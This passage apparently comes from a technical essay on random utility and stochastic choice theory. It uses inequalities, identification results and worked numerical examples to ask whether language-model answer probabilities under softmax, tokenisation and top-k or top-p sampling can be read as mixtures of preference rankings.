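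A very different pair of components fits just as well. One has probabilities 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 for A, B and C and is used one time in ten. The other has probabilities of about 0.728, 0.261 and 0.011 and is used the rest of the time. The original pair could be described as a firm supporter of A and someone nearly indifferent between A and B, while the new pair includes an occasional strong supporter of C. A program that fits the model by searching from a random starting point may return either pair, or any of infinitely many others.

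Since the likelihoods tie, a researcher may turn to a criterion that penalises complexity. The best known is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. In the form that Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, use, higher values are better:

$$\text{BIC} = \ell_{\max} - \frac{d}{2} \log n$$

Here $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest log-likelihood the model can reach, $d$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the number of answers. Many textbooks multiply the formula by −2, so that lower values are better.

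At a fixed temperature, the single softmax has two free parameters, because only the differences between its three scores matter. The alphabetical mixture also has two, since its three shares must sum to 1. The mixture of two softmaxes has five: two score differences for each component and the weight between them.

| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
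| Single softmax | 2 | −832.6 | 6.9 | −839.5 |
| Alphabetical mixture | 2 | −832.6 | 6.9 | −839.5 |
| Mixture of two softmaxes | 5 | −832.6 | 17.3 | −849.9 |

BIC cannot distinguish the single softmax from the alphabetical mixture, although they differ on every pair of letters. It scores the single softmax 10.4 better than the mixture of two softmaxes. If these last two models were equally plausible beforehand, the usual Bayesian reading of that margin gives odds of about 31,600 to 1 for the single softmax. With 10,000 answers in the same proportions, the odds would rise to a million to 1.

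All of that margin comes from the parameter count. Suppose an engineer built a system that tossed a coin before each answer and then used one of two sets of scores, with the 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.43, 0.44, 0.13 probabilities above. Its answers would have the same distribution as those of a system with one set of scores. BIC would still favour the single softmax by the same margin, which would grow with more data. Preferring the simpler formula is reasonable for describing the answers, but it doesn't test how the system produced them.

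The margin is also miscalculated. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on the parameters. In a well-behaved model, the likelihood has a single peak whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in every direction, so each parameter reduces the average by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. Taking logs gives BIC's penalty of $\frac{1}{2} \log n$ per parameter.

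The likelihood of the two-softmax mixture has no such peak. Its five parameters can move together in three independent ways without changing the predicted probabilities, so the likelihood is flat in three directions and falls off in only two. Drton and Plummer discuss how BIC's approximation breaks down in models with this kind of flatness, which they call singular models, and how subtracting the dimension of the flat set from the number of parameters gives a better bound on the penalty. Here 5 − 3 = 2, which reduces the penalty from 17.3 to 6.9. The single softmax has the same penalty, so the margin of 10.4 vanishes, apart from a term that depends on the prior and does not grow with the number of answers.

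Their simulations show the error in a simpler case. They fitted a mixture of two bell curves with three parameters, the two centres and a weight, to samples of 50 to 100 observations. On the scale they used, BIC predicts a slope of −3 against the logarithm of the sample size. The slope was −2.98 for data from two well-separated curves and about −1.62 for data from a single curve, close to the −1.5 that the theory of singular models predicts. BIC's penalty on the three-parameter mixture is therefore about twice what it should be when the data come from a single curve.

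BIC has a good record in many mixture problems. Drton and Plummer note that it is often consistent, meaning that with enough data it selects the smallest model that contains the true distribution, but that it tends to choose too few components in small samples. On a single menu, consistency doesn't help answer the question about preferences. A single softmax can produce any distribution in which every option has a positive probability, so it is always the smallest correct model, even for the engineer's coin-tossing system.

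The mixtures that statisticians can separate into components have more informative observations. One of Drton and Plummer's experiments drew counts from a mixture of four binomial distributions. Each count was the number of successes in 30 trials that shared the same success probability. They state that $i$ components can be recovered from such counts, up to relabelling, if $2i - 1$ is no larger than the number of trials. For four components, the condition requires at least seven trials. One answer to a two-letter question is a count from a single trial, for which the condition allows only one component.

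### One agent that spreads its choices

A further description of the same probabilities involves no rankings and no noise. Imagine an agent that has one fixed score for each option and sets the probabilities of its own choices. It wants a high expected score, but it also values spreading its choices out. The usual measure of spread is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero if the agent always picks the same option and largest if it picks all options equally often. The agent maximises

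$$\sum_i p_i u_i + T\,H(p)$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Temperature $T$ is now the price it will pay, in expected score, for a unit of entropy.

To solve the problem, introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero:

$$u_i - T(\log p_i + 1) - \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\log p_i = u_i/T$ minus a constant that is the same for every option, so each $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(u_i/T)$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this is the softmax again. Entropy is strictly concave, so the solution is the only maximum. The agent never sets a probability to zero, because moving a small enough amount of probability to an unused option always gains more from entropy than it loses in score.

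In the running example, the softmax probabilities give an expected score of 1.575 and an entropy of 0.832, for a total of 2.408. Always answering A would give a score of 2 and no entropy. Answering each letter a third of the time would give a score of 1 and an entropy of 1.099, for a total of 2.099. (The entropy of 0.832 has already appeared in another form: apart from rounding, the log-likelihood of −832.6 is −1,000 times it.)

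Economists have offered several reasons why a single decision-maker would behave like this. *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2022) reports a result by Matějka and McKay in which the decision-maker does not know how good the options are and gives up some utility to find out. If that loss is measured by entropy, the best policy leads to softmax choices, adjusted for the decision-maker's initial beliefs. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues themselves treat softmax as the behaviour of someone with a stable utility who runs short of time. The person tries to pick the best option but makes errors in judging them, and these errors shrink with more time. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, designers may add an entropy term to the reward, and Scheid and colleagues point out that the resulting rules have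 the same softmax form as choices with Gumbel noise. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies the wider family of such models, in which the penalty or bonus attached to the probabilities need not be entropy.

The entropy maximiser and the Plackett-Luce mixture give the same choice probabilities on every menu. For example, if C is removed and the scores of A and B stay the same, both pick A with probability 0.731. Observing more menus could rule out the alphabetical and reverse mixtures, but it could never show whether a chooser draws a Plackett-Luce ranking or maximises expected score plus entropy. The two accounts differ only in that the mixture also draws an order for B and C when the answer is A, and the entropy account does not.

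The softmax formula supports the conclusion that a language model has six rankings exactly as well as it supports the conclusion that the model has a taste for variety. Few people would draw the second conclusion from the formula. The sampler has no goal of producing variety, and Buchanan and Foster describe the randomness that temperature introduces as "only the decoding noise".

### The mixture as a summary

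A mixture over rankings can be a useful model without literally describing what happens inside a system. Economists, for example, fit random utility models to markets without any view about the minds of individual shoppers. It still matters what someone using a mixture this way is claiming.

In the usual application, a mixture over rankings describes a population. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes the standard reading, in which every person has a fixed preference and the randomness is in which person the analyst observes. If 66.5% of diners order dish A, an interviewer can ask those diners for their second choice, and their answers could show that the alphabetical mixture is right, or that the reverse mixture is. With a thousand runs of one prompt, there are no such people to interview. The runs can be described as a population of rankings, but whether anything in the model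 corresponds to the individual rankings is a separate empirical question.

For a single prompt, the summary also adds very little to the answer probabilities. "A ranks first in 66.5% of draws" restates that the model answered A 66.5% of the time. The summary can be used to simulate further answers to the same prompt at the same settings, but the three probabilities are enough for that. The two-softmax mixture has five free parameters, while the three probabilities have only two free values because they sum to 1. A mixture becomes a useful summary when the same few components account for answers to many different questions, including questions left out of the fitting.

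The shares also change with the temperature, even when the scores stay the same. A figure such as "9% of the model's preferences favour C" therefore depends on both the model and the sampler.

An analyst can get a unique mixture from one menu only by allowing at most one ranking for each first choice, which means 3 of the 6 possible rankings for three options and 5 of the 120 for five. Richer data relax this limit, but Chambers and Turansick show in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that the fraction of rankings a uniquely determined random utility model can admit still falls rapidly towards zero as options are added. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2026) find that an analyst can sometimes recover hidden types from aggregate choices alone, given some qualitative knowledge of how each type chooses and enough difference between the types. Data from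 a single menu give no such help, and a researcher who reports the alphabetical mixture chose every second and third place before looking at any answers.

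## What choices from several menus can settle

Choices from several menus can rule out a mixture over rankings, provided the chooser draws from the same mixture on every menu. That mixture must then account for all the choice probabilities at once, which is impossible for some sets of probabilities. If the analyst may assume a different mixture for each menu, the construction for a single menu always works, so no data can rule it out.

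### Regularity

The simplest restriction is regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of an option already there. Saito (2019) proves it in one line in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. Every ranking that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B, so the total share of rankings that put A first among all three cannot be larger than the share that put A above B.

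Suppose a chooser picks A 66.5% of the time from A, B and C, but only 60% of the time from A and B alone. Any ranking that puts A first among the three also puts A above B, so a mixture over rankings that gives A 66.5% on the first menu must give it at least 66.5% on the second. No mixture can therefore produce both percentages, however many rankings it contains.

A softmax with fixed scores obeys regularity, because a new option adds a positive weight to the denominator and leaves the numerators unchanged. But regularity permits much more than Luce's rule does. For example, the earlier deck, in which 60% of the rankings are A, B, C and 40% are C, B, A, obeys regularity but breaks Luce's rule.

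### The Block-Marschak inequalities

Block and Marschak found a larger set of inequalities that every mixture over rankings satisfies. Each one concerns an option $x$ and a menu $D$ that contains it. Write $p(x \mid E)$ for the probability of choosing $x$ from menu $E$. The inequality starts with the probability of choosing $x$ from $D$, then alternately subtracts and adds the probabilities of choosing it from larger menus:

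$$\sum_{E \supseteq D} (-1)^{|E|-|D|}\, p(x \mid E) \ge 0$$

The sum runs over every menu $E$ that contains all of $D$, including $D$ itself, and $|E|$ is the number of options in $E$. If the chooser uses a mixture, the sum equals the share of rankings in which $x$ beats everything else in $D$ and loses to everything outside $D$, so it cannot be negative. With three options, there are twelve such inequalities. In the table, $AB$ stands for the menu of A and B, and the values come from the running example with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at $T = 1$.

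| Must not be negative | Rankings whose share it equals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p(A \mid ABC)$ | A first | 0.665 |
| $p(B \mid ABC)$ | B first | 0.245 |
| $p(C \mid ABC)$ | C first | 0.090 |
| $p(B \mid BC) - p(B \mid ABC)$ | A, B, C | 0.486 |
| $p(C \mid BC) - p(C \mid ABC)$ | A, C, B | 0.179 |
| $p(A \mid AC) - p(A \mid ABC)$ | B, A, C | 0.216 |
| $p(C \mid AC) - p(C \mid ABC)$ | B, C, A | 0.029 |
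| $p(A \mid AB) - p(A \mid ABC)$ | C, A, B | 0.066 |
| $p(B \mid AB) - p(B \mid ABC)$ | C, B, A | 0.024 |
| $1 - p(A \mid AB) - p(A \mid AC) + p(A \mid ABC)$ | A last | 0.053 |
| $1 - p(B \mid AB) - p(B \mid BC) + p(B \mid ABC)$ | B last | 0.245 |
| $1 - p(C \mid AC) - p(C \mid BC) + p(C \mid ABC)$ | C last | 0.702 |

Six of the rows each isolate a single ranking, so an analyst with choices from every menu can recover the whole mixture by subtraction. Here that mixture is the Plackett-Luce distribution. For the chooser who picks A over B only 60% of the time, the same subtraction gives the ranking C, A, B a negative share, 0.600 − 0.665 = −0.065.

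With three options these inequalities add nothing to regularity. The six single-ranking rows are regularity itself, and each last-place row is the sum of two of them. With four options they do add something. Consider a chooser who takes A half the time from any menu of two or three options that includes it, and 40% of the time from the full menu of A, B, C and D. The other available options share the remaining probability equally, and on menus without A every option is equally likely. These probabilities satisfy regularity everywhere. But for A on the menu of A and B, the Block-Marschak sum is

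$$p(A \mid AB) - p(A \mid ABC) - p(A \mid ABD) + p(A \mid ABCD) = 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.4 = -0.1$$

Adding C to the menu of A and B doesn't lower the probability of choosing A, so no ranking in the mixture has C above A and A above B. Adding D instead doesn't lower it either, so no ranking has D above A and A above B. Every ranking that puts A above B must then have A at the top, and adding both C and D should still leave A's probability unchanged. In fact it drops to 0.4, so no mixture fits.

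In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that the inequalities are sufficient as well as necessary. If an analyst observes choices from every menu and none of the sums is negative, some mixture over rankings reproduces all the choices exactly. The economists Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik reached the same result in 1986 without knowing of Falmagne's proof, according to Saito.

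Treating each ranking as a path shows why the inequalities are enough. The path starts at the full menu and removes options from best to worst until none are left. The Block-Marschak sum for $x$ and $D$ is the total share of paths that reach $D$ and then remove $x$. For every menu between the full menu and the empty one, the share arriving equals the share leaving. Turansick describes how to turn the sums into a mixture. The analyst picks a path on which every sum is positive, gives that ranking a share equal to the smallest sum on the path, subtracts this amount from each sum on the path, and repeats. Arrivals and departures still balance after each subtraction, so the procedure can continue until every sum is zero. The assigned shares then reproduce the choices.

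Falmagne's theorem needs data from every menu, which experimenters rarely have. Four options form 11 menus with at least two members, and 25 options form more than 33 million. *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) shows that non-negative sums may no longer be enough when some choices are missing, and derives the extra inequalities that one type of incomplete data requires. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, treat missing data more generally by asking whether any choice probabilities for the unobserved menus would make every inequality hold. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Their own method still cut one test on a 25-option dataset from 57 hours to about 25 minutes.

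### Choices between pairs

Many experiments offer only two options at a time. Pairs alone can still test the narrower account, in which one fixed score per option and independent, identically distributed noise produce the choices. Under that account, the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores and increases with it. If A's score is at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two. This gives strong stochastic transitivity:

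$$\text{if } p(A \mid AB) \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p(B \mid BC) \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } p(A \mid AC) \ge \max\{p(A \mid AB),\, p(B \mid BC)\}$$

In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731, and A beats C with probability 0.881. The condition holds for any independent and identically distributed noise, including normal noise, so checking it tests the single-utility account without assuming that the noise is Gumbel.

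Mixtures over rankings have to satisfy only a weaker condition, the triangle inequality:

$$p(A \mid AC) \le p(A \mid AB) + p(B \mid BC)$$

Any ranking with A above C must have A above B or B above C, since otherwise B would be above A and below C at the same time. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, writes the condition in a form that covers both directions:

$$1 \le p(A \mid AB) + p(B \mid BC) + p(C \mid AC) \le 2$$

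Every ranking makes one or two of these statements true: "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". The average number of true statements over any mixture of rankings therefore lies between 1 and 2.

An example due to Condorcet satisfies the triangle inequality but violates strong stochastic transitivity. The rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each have a share of one third. A is above B in the first and third rankings, so A beats B two thirds of the time. Similarly, B beats C and C beats A with probability two thirds each. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C at least two thirds of the time, but A does so only one third of the time. No single utility with independent, identically distributed noise can produce this cycle. The probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A sum to 2, the most the triangle inequality allows.

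Because the sum is at its limit, the pairwise choice probabilities also determine the mixture. Only rankings that make two of the three statements true can appear, and these are the three rankings in the example. B, C, A is the only one with B above A, so its share must be one third, and the same argument gives the other two shares. If each option beat the next 70% of the time, the sum would be 2.1 and no mixture would fit.

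Si finds a milder case in an experiment on snacks. Subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84%. A mixture over rankings fits exactly:

| Ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
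| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

A breach of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't establish that there are several rankings. The data pool many people, and some may well prefer chocolate while others prefer fruit, but the breach may also arise because a single person finds some pairs harder to compare than others. Two chocolate bars differ in only a few ways, so the better one is obvious, while a chocolate bar and a packet of fruit sweets differ in many ways and are harder to compare. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models in which each option has one fixed utility but the difficulty of the comparison varies between pairs.

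Some data fit both explanations, but each also fits data that the other cannot. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, one person with the ranking A, B, C could produce the data by finding A and C hard to compare. No mixture over rankings could, because the three probabilities in the triangle condition sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which is above the limit of 2. A mixture does fit the cycle with probabilities of two thirds, but variable difficulty around one ranking does not, because A would have to rank above B, B above C and C above A. In the snack experiment and another on judgements of images, Si finds that differences between people account for the choices better than differences in difficulty.

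For up to five options, pairwise probabilities fit some mixture whenever every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequality. With more options, further conditions must also hold. Si gives an example with seven options that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but fits no mixture. In this example, when two options are close together in the order, each is chosen almost half the time, while options three or more places apart are almost never reversed. About half the rankings would have to reverse each neighbouring pair, which is impossible without also reversing some distant pairs.

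### Different mixtures with the same choices on every menu

With three options, the full menu gives two free probabilities and each of the three pairs gives one, for a total of five. A mixture over the six rankings also has five free shares.

With four options, there are more free shares than free probabilities. The full menu has 3 free probabilities, the four menus of three options have 2 each, and the six pairs have 1 each, for a total of 17. The 24 rankings have 23 free shares. The probabilities therefore leave six dimensions of the shares undetermined, unless the requirement that shares be non-negative fixes them. With five options, there are 49 free probabilities and 119 free shares.

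In 1998, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave an example of two decks that have no ranking in common but produce the same choice probabilities on all 11 menus of two or more options from A, B, C and D. One deck is half A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. The other is half A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. On any menu that includes both A and B, each deck gives A and B half the time each. If only one of A and B is available, both decks give it every time. If neither is available, both decks give C and D half the time each.

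In the first deck, A is above B exactly when C is above D, while in the second, A is above B exactly when D is above C. A single choice can reveal the order of A and B or the order of C and D, but not both. In both decks, half the paths reach the menu of C and D by removing A last, and half by removing B last. From there, half remove C and half remove D. The choice probabilities determine these proportions, but not which earlier removal goes with which later one.

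The same ambiguity affects a chooser who follows Luce's rule. If we add an option D with a score of −1 to the running example, the Plackett-Luce distribution gives all 24 rankings a positive share, including the four in Fishburn's example. We can then subtract 0.050 from the share of each ranking in the first deck and add 0.050 to the share of each ranking in the second.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | After the shift |
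|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.313 | 0.263 |
| B, A, D, C | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.115 | 0.165 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.146 | 0.196 |

The other 20 rankings keep their shares. Because the two decks give the same choices on every menu, the shift changes no choice probabilities, and the new mixture still obeys Luce's rule on all 11 menus. But it describes quite different preferences. In the Plackett-Luce distribution, rankings that begin A, B put C above D 73% of the time, and so do rankings that begin B, A. After the shift, the figures are 61% for rankings that begin A, B and 98% for those that begin B, A. Someone who took the mixture literally would conclude that a preference for B over A goes with a strong preference for C over D.

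Turansick proves that when Luce's rule holds on four or more options, the choices always fit several mixtures. He also shows that, even with choices from every menu, an analyst can determine which rankings have positive shares only when just one set of shares fits the choices. So if a language model followed Luce's rule on every menu drawn from a set of four options, we still could not determine from its choices which rankings to attribute to it.

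Extra assumptions can select one mixture. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Suleymanov with a rule that picks a unique mixture for any choices that fit random utility. In that mixture, once we know which options fill the top places, their order carries no information about the order of the rest. For choices that follow Luce's rule, this mixture is the Plackett-Luce distribution. Another approach arranges the options along a line, from left-wing to right-wing for example, and requires the rankings in the deck to move steadily from one end to the other. Turansick applies this approach to Fishburn's example, where the two decks produce the same choices and the analyst's assumed order determines which one qualifies. Only the first deck qualifies if the order is A, B, C, D, and only the second qualifies if it is A, B, D, C.

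Some mixtures on four or more options are unique without any such assumption. Chambers and Turansick show this for the "Latin square", which extends Condorcet's cycle. With four options, it consists of the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. No two of these rankings have the same set of options in their top one, two or three places, so their paths never meet between the full menu and the end. The analyst therefore doesn't have to work out which start of a path goes with which finish. This is why a mixture of few rankings can be recoverable even though a Plackett-Luce mixture, which contains every ranking, is not.

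### Three possible outcomes

An experimenter who has choices from every menu will find that Luce's rule holds, that it fails but some mixture over rankings fits the choices, or that no mixture fits them.

If Luce's rule holds, one fixed score per option plus Gumbel noise accounts for every choice. Mixtures over rankings also fit, but the data give no reason to think that their rankings are anything more than noise. Treating each noise draw as a real preference can also imply strange preferences. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) discusses a chooser who values each lottery at its expected utility plus independent noise. The underlying utility obeys expected utility theory, but the ranking from each noise draw violates it with probability one and may place a lottery below one that is worse in every respect.

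If Luce's rule fails but a mixture over rankings fits, the experimenter has data that fixed scores with Gumbel noise can't explain. The standard example, which Turansick traces to Gerard Debreu in 1960, is a commuter who chooses between a car and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's rule keeps the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1, and since the two buses are equally attractive, each option gets one third. But a second colour of bus shouldn't make the commuter drive less often, so we would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to get a quarter each, which moves the odds of car against red bus to 2 to 1.

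A deck of four rankings, each with a share of one quarter, produces these choices. The rankings, from best to worst, are car, red, blue; car, blue, red; red, blue, car; and blue, red, car. One natural reading is that the commuter has two moods, one for driving and one for the bus, and no preference about colour. A single utility can't produce these choices with any independent, identically distributed noise. Each pair splits evenly, so all three scores must be equal, and equal scores give each option one third, whereas the deck gives the car one half.

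Correlated noise does help. Suppose all three options have the same fixed score, and the two buses share almost all of their noise. On a day when the red bus seems appealing, the blue bus seems equally appealing. The car then competes in effect with one bus and wins half the time. Economists often use an intermediate case, the nested logit, which groups similar options and lets their noise be correlated. With equal scores, the car's probability on the full menu is

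$$p(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the noise is independent and the car gets 0.333. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the buses' noise has a correlation of 0.75 and the car gets 0.414, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 the car's probability approaches one half. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) characterises such models with a restricted form of constant odds. Removing an option leaves the odds between two others unchanged if it is dissimilar to both. Removing the car therefore leaves the odds between the buses alone, but removing the blue bus may change the odds between the car and the red bus.

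We cannot use choice data of this kind to distinguish moods from correlated noise, because the two are mathematically the same. Condorcet's cycle is an example. Suppose A, B and C have equal scores, and their noise is (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 2), with equal probability. Each option's noise is then 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the noise terms are identically distributed but not independent. The totals rank the options ABC, BCA or CAB. We can describe this chooser as having three utilities or as having one utility with dependent noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid note that, on a finite set of options, one fixed utility plus unrestricted noise covers every random utility model.

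A language model that answers with one letter could produce this pattern more simply, because it computes new scores for each prompt. It could score the car and the red bus equally when they are the only options, then score each bus 0.69 below the car when there are two buses. Softmax would give the car and the red bus a probability of one half each on the first menu, and give the car one half and each bus one quarter on the second. The noise would be independent on both menus, and each answer would come from a single set of scores. A mixture over rankings would fit the choices from both menus, but it would not describe how the model produced them.

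If no mixture fits, neither several utilities nor correlated noise can explain the choices, as long as the deck or the noise distribution stays the same on every menu. The chooser who takes A more often once C is available is an example, and Chang and colleagues report a failure of this kind for two language models. Something in the process must depend on the menu, though not necessarily the preferences. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, describe choosers who ignore any option that another on the menu dominates, and apply Luce's rule to the rest. Suppose A, B and C have fixed weights of 1, 3 and 1, and C dominates B. From A and B, the chooser takes A a quarter of the time. When C joins the menu, the chooser ignores B and takes A and C half the time each. Adding C doubles A's probability, which violates regularity, even though the weights stay the same.

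## When answers are not one softmax over the options

The choosers considered so far pick an option in a single step. A language model picks tokens, and a researcher turns one or more tokens into a recorded answer. Between the logits and the recorded answer, the sampler may drop unlikely tokens, the model may write a sentence or several pages of reasoning, and the researcher may merge different spellings of one letter. Some of these steps preserve a softmax over the options, but others break Luce's rule. One widely available sampler setting can even produce answers that no fixed mixture over rankings fits, although each option's score stays fixed.

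### From tokens to options

Some vocabularies contain more than one token for the letter A, for example one with a space in front and one without. Buchanan and Foster add up the softmax probabilities of all the tokens that stand for a label. They note that this is equivalent to giving the label a single combined logit,

$$u_A = T \log \sum_r \exp(u_r/T)$$

where $r$ runs over the label's tokens. As in the raffle, several Gumbel draws for one label amount to a single draw with a higher score, so the softmax survives this step exactly.

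However, the combined score depends on the temperature. Suppose option A has two tokens, each with a logit of 2, and option B has one token with a logit of 2.5.

| Temperature | Combined score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 2.5 | 0.424 |
| 1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 0.548 |
| 2 | 3.39 | 2.5 | 0.609 |

When each label is a single token, temperature never changes which label is more likely. Here B leads at temperature 0.5 and A leads at 1, because A's second spelling gives it another chance to be sampled, which matters more when the noise is large. An analyst comparing the options' scores therefore has to specify the temperature.

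When the options are words rather than letters, some of the competing ways to write an answer are not on the menu. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single answer. If only one of them is on the menu, the other takes probability away from it. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives an example in which the right option, "whirlpool bath", loses to "puddle" for this reason. According to the paper, the problem can't change the top answer if the total probability outside the menu is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If two options have 0.40 and 0.25 and other strings have 0.35, counting synonyms of the second option could put it ahead. With 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the first option would stay ahead even if all the other strings were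 synonyms of the second.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by reweighting each option according to how likely the model is to produce it in that kind of task without the particular question. This consistently improved accuracy on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tried. But the reweighted scores are no longer the sampler's probabilities, so a researcher who treats them as choice probabilities is not studying how the model samples.

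Discarding draws outside the menu leaves a softmax over the options, as the three-letter example showed, but this requires knowing the probability of every option. Commercial services often return only the most likely tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which simulates survey answers from different countries, requests the top 20. Its procedure gives each missing option an equal share of the unlisted probability, capped at the probability of the least likely option that did appear, and then rescales. Suppose the list contains A at 0.70, B at 0.20, C at 0.02 and 17 other tokens that total 0.05. D is missing, and the unlisted probability is 0.03. The rule gives D 0.02, the same as C. But D must be less likely than every token on the list, and the least likely of the 17 others has at most 0.003. The rule therefore makes D at least six times too likely,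 and the odds of C against D come from the rule rather than from the model. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) avoids this guess by restricting the vocabulary to the options before sampling, where the software permits it.

The first token can also be a poor guide to the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the examples "I believe the answer is A", whose first token is not one of the options, and "A possible answer could be C", whose first token matches an option the model did not choose. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the model's written answer, more so for models that were worse at following instructions.

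Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.3, B with 0.2 and "I" with 0.5, and that replies beginning with "I" end in A 20% of the time and in B 80%. A researcher who reads only first tokens and rescales the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1 reports 60% for A. One who reads whole replies reports 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%. The 60% comes from a single softmax, while the 40% is already from a mixture, because it averages over replies that start with an answer and replies that start with "I".

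Researchers can avoid this by writing the start of the reply themselves. For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster begin the model's response with "I choose Option" and read the logits of the next token. This gives a single softmax over the options, but the results describe only replies that begin with those three words, and the model might answer differently if it wrote its own opening.

### Top-k and top-p

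Hydari and Iqbal define the two usual rules for dropping unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$. Under either rule, the sampler rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to 1, so those tokens keep their softmax odds against one another.

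Top-k sampling breaks constant odds across menus. In the running example, A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and $T = 1$. If the sampler keeps two tokens, the odds of B against C are 2.7 to 1 when they are the only options. Adding A pushes C out of the top two, so the odds become infinite even though no score has changed. A mixture over rankings still fits these choices, with shares of 0.462 for A, B, C; 0.269 for A, C, B; 0.150 for B, A, C; and 0.119 for B, C, A.

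With four options, it's possible that no mixture over rankings fits. Suppose A, B, C and D have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the sampler again keeps the top two. It picks C one third of the time from A, C and D, and two fifths of the time from B, C and D. It never picks C from the full menu, so no ranking in a mixture could put C first overall. The rankings that put C above A and D therefore can't overlap with those that put C above B and D. Both groups put C above D, so C would have to beat D at least 73% of the time, but it does so only 67% of the time. A researcher who checked only regularity would miss this failure, because top-k with fixed scores always obeys regularity: adding an option never lowers the total weight of the tokens that survive. In practice, $k$ is much larger than 2. Hydari and Iqbal's demonstration code keeps 50 tokens, which would usually leave room for all the letters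 on a short menu.

With only three options, top-p sampling can produce choices that no mixture over rankings can. Suppose A has a weight of 7, B has a weight of 3, and the threshold is 0.68. When the menu is A and B, A's probability of 0.7 reaches the threshold, so the sampler cuts B and always chooses A. Adding C with a weight of 1 lowers A's probability to 0.636, so the sampler keeps B as well. A and B together reach 0.909, so it cuts C, and B's probability of being chosen rises from 0 to 0.3.

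Adding C raises B's probability from 0 to 0.3, which violates regularity, so no fixed mixture over rankings fits both menus. The chooser has one fixed score per option and independent Gumbel noise, but an ordinary sampler setting makes its choices fail the test for random utility in the broad sense. Someone who saw only the answers might look for a change in the model's preferences between the two menus, although only the set of tokens the sampler kept changed.

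A single token outside the menu with a weight of 1, such as the first word of a longer reply, keeps B from being cut just as the extra option does. So with top-p on, the odds between A and B depend on what else the model might have written, even if off-menu draws are discarded. Buchanan and Foster set the top-p threshold to 1, which keeps the whole vocabulary, because truncation would break the random utility representation their method relies on.

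Temperature can also change which options the sampler keeps. Hydari and Iqbal compute the top-p set after applying the temperature. With the running example and a threshold of 0.85, the sampler then keeps only A at $T = 0.5$, A and B at $T = 1$, and all three letters at $T = 2$. Karvonen and colleagues list the filter before the step that applies the temperature. If that is the literal order, the sampler keeps A and B at every temperature. Two programs with the same settings could therefore differ in whether they can ever output C.

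Economists have models for choosers who never pick some options. In Echenique and Saito's most general version, each menu has a set of options that can be chosen, and the chooser applies Luce's rule to that set. Top-k and top-p with fixed scores both fit this model, but it doesn't restrict how the set varies from menu to menu. Their two-stage version, with the dominated options described earlier, is stricter, and the top-p example breaks two of its axioms. Under one axiom, an option that is never chosen over A alone should never be chosen from a larger menu that contains A, but B is chosen when C is added. Under the other, removing an option that is never chosen should change nothing, but removing C lowers B's probability from 30% to 0.

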